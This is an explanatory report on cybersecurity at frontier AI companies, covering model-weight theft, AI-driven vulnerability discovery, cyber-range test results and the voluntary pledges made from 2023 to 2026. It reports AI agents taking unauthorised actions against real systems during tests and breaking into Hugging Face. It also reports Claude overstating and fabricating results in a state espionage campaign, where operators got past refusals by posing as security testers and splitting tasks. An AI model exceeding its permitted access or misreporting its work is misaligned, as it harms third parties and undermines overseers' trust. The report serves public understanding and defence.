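# Cybersecurity at frontier AI companies: their pledges, AI used for defence, and whether voluntary commitments work

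## What needs defending, and what makes a commitment voluntary?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have made public promises about cybersecurity, the protection of computers, networks and data against theft, spying and sabotage. Some of the promises concern the companies' own systems, and others concern everyone else's, because a model that writes software well can also find flaws in other people's software. Most of the promises are voluntary, and people disagree about how much a voluntary promise is worth.

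### Three tasks under one name

At an AI company the word "cybersecurity" covers three tasks, and a company can do well at one while failing at another.

The most familiar security task at an AI company is protecting its models and secrets from theft. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring or usage rules, and the company cannot recall the copy.

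A newer task is keeping the company's own agents out of other people's systems. An agent is an AI model that takes actions with software tools over many steps, and developers routinely test agents on hacking exercises to learn what they can do. In July 2026, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. This happened in 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge, which AISI ran across several models. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

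Defence also includes helping others repair their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one such effort, in which the company and about 50 partner organisations use a model called Claude Mythos Preview to search widely used programs for flaws.

The measures for these tasks overlap only in part. For its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed encrypting checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) to guard against theft, and monitoring the model's full record of work to guard against the model's own actions. The tasks also raise the stakes for one another, because a model good enough to repair the world's software is well worth stealing and can do more damage if an agent built on it escapes human control.

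### The life of a vulnerability

In an invented example, a volunteer looks after a small library for opening image files. The library is open-source, so anyone may read its code and build it into their own products. It uses the size stated at the top of each file without checking it. If that size is false, the library writes over memory that it should leave alone, and an attacker could use a carefully made image to take control of the device that opens it. A photo app on several million phones contains the library. The volunteer is called the library's maintainer. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. The carefully made image is an exploit, which turns a vulnerability into a working attack.

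An AI model scans the library and reports the mistake. At this stage the report is only a candidate finding, which nobody else has confirmed. The next step is triage, which checks that the flaw is real, new and serious. Anthropic or one of the security firms it works with reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and then writes a detailed report for the maintainer. They take this care because maintainers already receive a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports.

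Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the software's maintainer. The finder withholds the details from the public until the maintainer releases a patch (a software change that removes the vulnerability) or a set period ends, usually 90 days. Secrecy keeps the details from attackers while the maintainer works on the patch. The deadline keeps the maintainer from ignoring the report indefinitely, because the details are published when the period ends even if no patch exists.

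Suppose the maintainer publishes a patch on day 20. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, would wait another 30 days and publish the details of the flaw on day 50. Under Anthropic's policy, the wait is about 45 days, which would put publication around day 65. Google added its 30-day wait in 2021 because, as The Record explained at the time, installing an update can take days or weeks in a complex corporate network. The flaw will normally also get a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to it by the same number.

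On day 20, however, no phone is safer yet, because the developer of the photo app still has to notice the new version of the library, build it into the app and ship an update, which each user then has to install. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, called the wait for the app developer the "upstream patch gap" and reported that it significantly lengthens the life of a vulnerability. Project Zero therefore began a trial in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team announces that a report exists, naming the product and the deadline but giving no technical details, so that developers who build on the product know to watch for a fix.

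Google said in 2020 that 97.7% of the vulnerabilities it reported to software makers were fixed within 90 days, according to Security Magazine. That rate is impressive, but it covers only the time from report to patch and leaves out how long the patch takes to reach users' phones.

AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than checking, disclosing and patching them. By May 2026 Anthropic considered that these later steps had replaced finding flaws as the limit on progress. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

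### One skill for attack and defence

An attacker who wanted to use the image-library flaw would start as the defender did, by reading the code, suspecting the mistake and building an exploit to confirm it. They would differ only in what they did with the exploit. Mythos Preview, for example, built an exploit for wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, that would let someone forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise a bank's website. The exploit proved to Anthropic that wolfSSL needed a patch, which it now has, but a criminal could have used the same exploit for fraud. Because of this dual-use problem, a company that removed the skill from its model would also take it away from defenders.

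Attackers can benefit from the skill sooner than defenders. An attacker needs only one exploit and can use it the day it works, while a defender has to wait for the report to be triaged, the maintainer to fix the flaw, the app developer to adopt the fix and the user to install it. Faster discovery therefore favours attackers as long as patches are slow to reach users. However, a company can give defenders a model before the public gets it, and a single patch protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic expects defence to gain in the long run, because developers will catch flaws before they ship their code, but it considers the period until then dangerous. Anthropic sells these models, so it seems right to discount its optimism somewhat, but its reasoning is plausible.

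In at least one well-documented case, a state has used the skill for attack. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group aimed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. By its estimate, the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack and the choice of which data to take.

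Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators got around this by posing as employees of legitimate security firms, presenting the job as defensive testing, and splitting it into pieces that each looked harmless. The deception worked because real defensive testing consists of the same requests. Most of the tools were also open-source programs that professional testers use every day.

During the campaign, Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic saw this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The account relies entirely on Anthropic's own view of how its product was used. It is good evidence that such misuse happened, but weak evidence of how common it is.

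### How capable the models are now

Tests from 2026 suggest that the obstacle has shrunk. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to break into. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model did better and also completed "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment. Both ranges were easy targets because nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

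AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with strong access controls and automated protection on its machines. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy contains no weak path put there for the model to find. AISI reported the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

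| Reported | Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 runs |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 runs |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
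| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs |

The attacks were cheap. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the level above "High" on its scale.

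Several features of the test made the job easier than a real attack would be. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the models ran without their safeguards, some Windows protections were off, and a setup error let the models reach internal services that should have required a break-in. No security team was watching either, which probably matters most, because fifteen hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided. One reason is that Zero Energy may be better secured than many real networks, as Haigh noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s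 Offensive Capabilities*.

The caveat about missing safeguards applies only for a limited time, because some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of its test, trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

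The skill's rate of growth is harder to estimate. AISI estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the measure can capture little further improvement.

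### From pledge to conduct to outcome

With capabilities at this level, the companies' promises matter more, and so does the kind of promise they make. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. The company may still lose customers, staff or reputation, and a separate law may punish the same behaviour.

Many public statements don't meet even this standard. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter urging organisations to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, but Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* noted that the signatories didn't commit to any action, deadline or sum of money. A promise to "take security seriously" is too vague to break, whereas an outsider with the right records could show that a company had broken a promise to report every confirmed flaw to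 the maintainer within a week.

If a company makes that second promise, the promise is its pledge. Its conduct is what it does afterwards, in this case which reports it sends and how soon. The outcome is the change in security that follows, such as fewer successful attacks on the software's users. Good conduct does not guarantee a good outcome. Even if the company reported the image-library flaw on time and the maintainer patched it within days, the phones would stay exposed if the app's developer never adopted the new version.

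Each link needs its own evidence. For the pledge, the evidence is the exact wording, the date and any later revisions, since the company can rewrite it. For conduct, a company's own account is a start, but records that outsiders can inspect, or tests by a body with real access, are stronger evidence. The company's conduct before the pledge also matters. If it was already sending such reports within a week, the pledge did not change its conduct, even if the company kept it.

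Project Zero publishes both its disclosure rule and its list of reports, so anyone can check whether Google follows its own deadlines. Willis also wants the new announcements to let the public track how long a fix takes to reach a user's device, which comes close to measuring an outcome. However, the 97.7% figure does not show how many flaws software makers would have fixed in 90 days without the threat of publication.

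Outcomes are the hardest link to establish, for different reasons in each of the three tasks. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish a company that has prevented every theft of its weights from one that has failed to notice a theft. Counts of agents breaking into other people's systems include only the break-ins that someone detected and then admitted to. In software repair, a rising number of CVEs may mean that programs have become less secure or that more people and models are searching them for flaws. To tell whether users are safer, one would need to know how many installed the patches and how many attacks succeeded, and compare those figures with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

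## What have AI companies promised on cybersecurity?

Between July 2023 and November 2026, frontier AI companies signed five joint pledges related to cybersecurity, and OpenAI published its own action plan. The early pledges mostly addressed theft. Companies promised to guard their model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. By the autumn of 2026, after AI companies' own agents had broken into other people's systems, the promises also covered what the models themselves might do. Few clauses specify both an action and a date, and none includes a penalty for breaking it.

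### Guarding weights and rewarding reports, 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to act on them immediately, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* lists all 16.

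Two of the commitments are about security, and the rest concern other matters, such as testing models before release and labelling AI-generated content. In the first, which Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) summarises as investment in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", the companies promised to protect model weights that they had not released. An insider threat is a member of staff who might steal or leak the weights. Each company would treat the weights as core intellectual property, give access only to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights somewhere suitably secure. The commitment covers only unreleased weights, so a company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download does not have to protect them.

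The companies' second promise was to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, including unsafe model behaviour as well as conventional bugs. A company could set up a bounty scheme, contest or prize, or add its AI systems to its existing bug bounty for ordinary software. This promise is much easier to check than the first, because a bounty scheme has to be visible to outsiders to attract reports.

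Both promises applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other models on the market in mid-2023, and the companies meant them to last until regulation covered the same ground. The government also saw them as a first step. In its announcement, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, it promised an executive order and an attempt at bipartisan legislation.

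The commitments named nobody to check whether the companies kept them, and a new administration may have no interest in holding companies to promises made to the previous one. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked the 16 signatories whether they would keep the promises they had made to Biden. Only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which doesn't mean they had withdrawn.

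The second joint pledge had a wider membership. In May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually known as the Seoul commitments. The signatories included American companies as well as Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. The commitments repeated the two security promises of 2023 almost word for word.

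They also added a more demanding commitment, that each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's own policy on which protections it will have in place at each level of model capability. It had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them, including through security controls for unreleased weights. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

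This let outsiders check whether each company had published a document by a set date. However, each company sets its own thresholds, so a company can keep the promise easily by choosing undemanding ones. The companies could also withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. That exception is reasonable for security, since a full description of a company's defences would help attackers, but it also means that the public learns least about the protections that are hardest to judge from outside.

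### OpenAI's action plan

The next two documents concern the defence of other people's systems more than the companies' own. On 29 April 2026 OpenAI published an action plan, which it announced in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). It had consulted security experts from federal and state government and from large companies, and it arranged the plan under five "pillars":

1. democratising cyber defence, by which OpenAI means giving defensive tools to trusted people across society rather than to a few large institutions;
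2. coordinating across government and industry;
3. strengthening security around the most advanced cyber capabilities;
4. preserving visibility and control once models are in use;
5. enabling users to protect themselves.

The first pillar makes the third and fourth harder to carry out. Each additional hospital or water company with access to a capable model adds an account that an attacker could take over and a customer whose use OpenAI has to monitor. OpenAI's answer is to widen access among "trusted actors", but it then has to make the difficult decision of whom to trust.

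The pillars are general aims. OpenAI's announcement gives no date or quantity for any of them, so nobody could tell when the company had met or missed one. Because OpenAI made the plan alone, it can change it without anyone else's agreement.

### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI and many other organisations published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The day before, OpenAI had released its technical report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face. TechInformed, a technology news site, counted more than 150 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, several major banks and Hugging Face. Axios had reported a lower figure, probably because new organisations could still join the list with approval.

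The signatories argue that defenders have a "limited window". They expect AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread and sophisticated within months, as capable models appear around the world. The same models also allow defenders to clear away weaknesses that have built up over years, if they start now. The letter has a list of requests for each of four groups:

- Every organisation should treat cyber defence with the urgency of an incident in progress, putting it ahead of everything except critical operations. It should fix its most dangerous weaknesses first and build systems that give each user and program only the access they need.
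- Cybersecurity companies and their technology partners should test defences continuously against the most capable models, help the operators of essential services to install AI-based tools, and share what they learn about attackers.
- Governments should pay for the defence of services that lack staff or money, speed up trusted-access programmes (which give vetted defenders models that the public cannot use), coordinate the response to incidents and "impose costs on attackers".
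- Frontier AI companies should provide access to models, "significant funding", training and hands-on help. They should also make agents traceable, invest in authorised testing, report flaws privately and share tools with governments and open-source maintainers.

The letter mentions "significant funding" but gives no amount. Axios noted that the signatories made no specific commitments, and TechInformed found no indication of which of them would supply the money, the intelligence or the help, or by when.

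The signatories propose three measures of progress: how many organisations are protected, how quickly attacks are contained and whether fixes work. These are good measures, and the last two come close to measuring outcomes. But the letter gives no starting figure or target and names no body to collect the numbers. The signatories also ask the cybersecurity companies, not the AI companies, to measure progress.

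In their own list, the AI companies did not ask one another to keep agents under control during tests or to protect their weights from theft, even though the letter came out a day after the report on Hugging Face. The closest items are traceable identities for agents and shared advice on continuous monitoring. The letter is about helping others, but many readers at the time were more worried about the AI companies themselves.

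The letter could be criticised for advertising its signatories' products. TechInformed noted that some signatories tied the appeal to products they already sold. The password-manager company 1Password, for example, pointed to its integrations with OpenAI, Claude Code and other AI products, which let agents use a system without exposing the underlying passwords. In the letter itself, the signatories advise every organisation to use cheaper models for broad coverage and the most capable ones for the hardest problems, and they ask governments to fund defence and widen access to models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell those models, so a water company that followed the advice with public money might well end up paying several of the signatories.

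The charge does not make the advice bad. Patching known flaws, restricting access and replacing obsolete systems were standard recommendations long before anyone sold AI for the purpose, and banks, which mostly buy security products, also signed. But the charge does weaken the letter as evidence of commitment, because urging others to spend money costs a signatory nothing and may earn it some. The suspicion would be much harder to sustain if the AI companies had said how much they would spend themselves.

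### The White House accord and its dates

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), so the accord applies to today's models. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign the accord.

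The accord is one page long, and its core is four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, from a conservative news outlet, quotes the clauses in full. Each company promises to:

1. run internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that ensure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
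2. give an internal team the power to check that those controls work and to fix what doesn't;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
4. assign an independent committee of its board of directors to oversee all this and receive the reports.

The clause on hacking is new. No earlier joint pledge included a specific promise to keep a company's own models out of other people's systems, and the companies probably would not have made one without the events of that summer.

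The layers resemble companies' financial controls, with internal checks, an outside audit and a board committee overseeing both. Financial auditors work to common accounting standards, but Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing. Each company therefore picks its own examiner, and two companies could pass very different audits. The six companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which may eventually fill the gap.

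Nothing in the accord makes the promises enforceable. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors, but did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator. Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

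The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and announced some. According to the broadcaster CNA, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet and review its compliance by the same date.

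Setting dates is a real improvement, and these dates are close, but the wording is weak in two places. A company that "aims" to hold a board meeting and doesn't hold it has arguably kept its word. More importantly, the companies promised in September to introduce controls that would stop their models from breaking into other systems, but by 31 December they owe only "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls", in the White House's words as quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The deadline therefore covers only the plan for the controls. If an agent escaped from a test in January, its developer could reply that the relevant control was still on the roadmap.

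Each company must also hire an auditor a month before it has to have the minimum standards. The auditor might use that month to press for stricter standards, or might equally have little to audit against.

### The Paris call

Six weeks after the accord, on 9 November 2026, President Macron of France brought together about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, some by video link. The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Published accounts differ on who signed it, largely because some counted the people at the meeting and others counted the names on the text.

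The French presidency's communiqué, as reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), from a Paraguayan newspaper, lists leaders from eight countries besides France, together with executives from seven companies. The signatories are a different set. The Canadian prime minister's office published their names, which appear in Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), from a Turkish news channel:

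- six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia;
- four civil-society organisations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom sent leaders to the meeting but are not on this list. The Canadian broadcaster Global News named Japan among the first endorsers, apparently confusing attendance with signing. The Canadian technology site BetaKit noted that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta were important absences from the list. The American treasury secretary did attend the meeting. The call remains open to new signatories.

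Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed up to both the White House accord and the Paris terms. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the White House accord, and Microsoft accepted only the Paris terms. No single set of promises therefore covered all the leading American developers in late 2026.

In the Paris call, developers of advanced models promised to inform the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate those systems, strengthen internal oversight and set up ways to interrupt a model's operation. Governments promised to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable when a model causes large-scale damage. Together, they promised to build a common framework for evaluating models, with particular attention to malicious use, including cyberattacks, and to loss of control. They also promised to publish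 non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository, and to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, including cyber incidents.

The repository could be the most useful of these. Each developer now reports its tests in its own way, and a common format would let outsiders compare different companies' models, as Global News observed. On interruption, ABC Color reported that the developers promised to have a mechanism for shutting systems down when things go wrong, which leaves them free to decide not to use it. That is narrower than the promise BetaKit described, which was to shut the systems down.

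Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French communiqué. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow up, "because it hasn't worked before".

### The pledges compared

| Pledge | Signatories | Main duty on cybersecurity | Deadline | Who checks | Penalty |
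|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Invest in protecting unreleased weights; reward outside reports of flaws | Immediate | Nobody named | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | The same two duties; publish a safety framework that covers security controls | Framework by February 2025 | Nobody named, though anyone can read the frameworks | None |
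| OpenAI's action plan, April 2026 | OpenAI alone | Work in five areas, chiefly to equip defenders | None in the announcement | Nobody named | None |
| Open letter, August 2026 | More than 150 organisations | For AI companies: give defenders models, funding, training and help | None | Nobody named | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 companies and President Trump | Controls against unintended hacking; internal team; outside auditor; board committee | Team, auditor and roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards and board review by 31 January 2027 | An auditor that each company hires, and its own board | None |
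| Paris call, November 2026 | 6 states, 10 companies, 4 civil-society organisations | Disclose risks; allow independent evaluation; report serious incidents; be able to interrupt models | None in the French communiqué | Independent evaluators, not yet named | None |

The last column is the same for every pledge, so the pledges differ mainly in whether anyone could catch a company breaking them. An outsider could show that a company had broken the White House accord's promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, because the promise specifies an act, a date and a responsible party. On 1 January 2027 a journalist can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is and when the contract began, and a company that has no answer has broken the promise. But the promise covers only the hiring, so a company could keep it by engaging a friendly firm on narrow terms and ignoring its findings.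 None of the published clauses obliges a company to release the auditor's report.

The 2023 promise to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards sets no amount and no baseline, so any spending satisfies it, including spending the company had already planned. Even a theft of the model weights would not prove that the company broke the promise, because it never promised that the investment would work. The text under the promise lists more specific measures, such as giving access only to staff who need it, but only people inside the company can see whether it follows them.

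The companies have set deadlines for appointments, meetings and documents, which are easy to date, but not for security results. The choice has little to do with how important each promise is, since protecting model weights from a determined thief matters more than signing an auditor's contract before New Year.

### The case for promising before the law requires it

The signatories' best argument for their agreement is speed. The open letter predicts that the danger will grow within months, and legislation in Washington has been moving much more slowly. Congress is at an impasse, Duball writes, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. The agreement went from signature to dated milestones in about nine weeks, which is some advantage if Congress's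 ideas can become outdated before they become law.

The companies also argue that they should try these measures before they become law, so that the law can copy what works. The accord's signatories wrote that as the technology develops it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would take the steps whether or not anyone required it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start". The idea has some support. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes many of the accord's principles, among them independent third-party evaluation.

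Trump also argued that the models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to get into them. This may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the accord's third layer, which consists of outsiders getting into the models.

Critics reply that the companies have the wrong incentives and that moving faster won't fix them. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that developers are racing one another while the public bears the consequences of their unsafe decisions. In his view, only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the danger. A promise without a penalty doesn't change the incentives, because a company that spends time on an honest audit still falls behind a rival that doesn't.

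Much depends on whether a pledge is a stopgap until a law is passed or a substitute for one. In 2023 the pledges could plausibly be seen as a stopgap, since the White House was drafting an executive order and said it would seek legislation. That view is harder to accept in 2026. Crowell & Moring reads the accord as giving no support to immediate legislation, and Trump, its most powerful signatory, continues to oppose a federal law. The companies can fairly say that they acted before a law could be passed, though Trump's opposition is one of the obstacles to passing one.

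The companies may have their own reasons to want legislation eventually. Antitrust law forbids rivals to collude, so competitors who meet regularly to agree on standards run a legal risk. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. If the standards were written into law, the companies would have less need to negotiate them with one another.

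## How do AI companies protect their own models from theft?

In 2023, the companies promised to protect their unreleased model weights but did not say which attackers they would protect them from. Amateurs are easy to keep out, but stopping a determined intelligence service may be beyond any company today. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, tried to make the promise measurable in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies, and defined five levels of protection. Several companies now refer to those levels in their policies.

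### Who would steal a model, and what they would gain

Training a frontier model takes a vast amount of computing, data and know-how. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who copies the weights gets the result of that spending and needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts) and hardware to run it. In 2024, running a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights, and a thief might even work it out from them.

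Someone who stole a model would escape the company's monitoring and could retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Anthropic runs separate programs that block requests for help with biological weapons, but they only cover requests to the copy on its servers.

A criminal group could use such a model for fraud and break-ins, or demand a ransom for it. A rival company could save years of research, and a state could gain a tool for spying or sabotage. Any of them might work through an insider. RAND lists bribery, extortion and getting a chosen candidate hired among the ways to gain access to the weights. Its experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

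RAND identified 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets. Some are cheap; a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. States have far greater resources, and once a state has built its tools, it can use them on another company at little extra cost.

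Few thefts of AI models are publicly known. By mid-2024 RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irretrievably. The models belonged to Meta and Mistral, and the press described both cases as leaks, not break-ins. But hackers have stolen other secrets from companies that now build frontier models. In Operation Aurora, which became public in 2010, attackers used targeted phishing to steal trade secrets from Google and other American companies. In 2022 Microsoft confirmed that the group Lapsus$ had stolen some of its source code.

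The short public record of attacks is not very reassuring, because many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each security level (SL) by the strongest attacker that a system should be able to stop, then lists the minimum measures it thinks a company would need. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

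| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Typical measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews, a bug bounty |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, attack exercises by an elite outside team |
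| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outbound data, encryption of weights in use, integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

The gap between SL2 and SL3 matters because SL2 does not cover insiders, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The step from SL3 to SL4 is probably the most expensive to date for a commercial company. At SL4, a company can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the most sensitive points, and may have to build its data centres differently. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may hold many vulnerabilities that nobody else knows about, and each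 could defeat a layer.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible". It expected companies to need help from national-security agencies, and some of the necessary equipment did not yet exist. The 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the level into requirements for data centres. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the American think tank IFP, proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

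The levels are less exact than they look. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND describes its lists of measures as a starting point, not a standard for certifying companies.

IFP warns that AI models will make less-resourced attackers more dangerous, and the cheap takeovers in the Zero Energy test give some reason to believe it. A criminal group with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra may be able to do things that RAND expected only of states. If so, a company could implement every measure on the 2024 list for SL3 and still fall below SL3, because the level depends on which attackers it can stop.

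### The main defences

Companies can make theft harder by limiting how many people and machines hold a copy of the model's weights. Each copy has to be guarded, and a thief will target the least protected one. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, but that the practice would probably decline. The alternative is to keep the weights on a small number of monitored servers and let staff use them through a restricted program. Researchers can then study how a model answers questions without having their own copy.

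RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted that a company cannot secure its weights without cutting that number aggressively, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The choice is easier if people use the model through a good restricted program, because many can then use it while few can copy it.

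**Approval by two people.** Anthropic announced in May 2025 that nobody could access its model weights without a second person's authorisation. This was one of more than 100 controls it introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. Under the rule, a corrupt employee, or a hacker with one employee's password, cannot get access alone. The rule protects less well if two people work together, or if a busy colleague approves every request without reading it.

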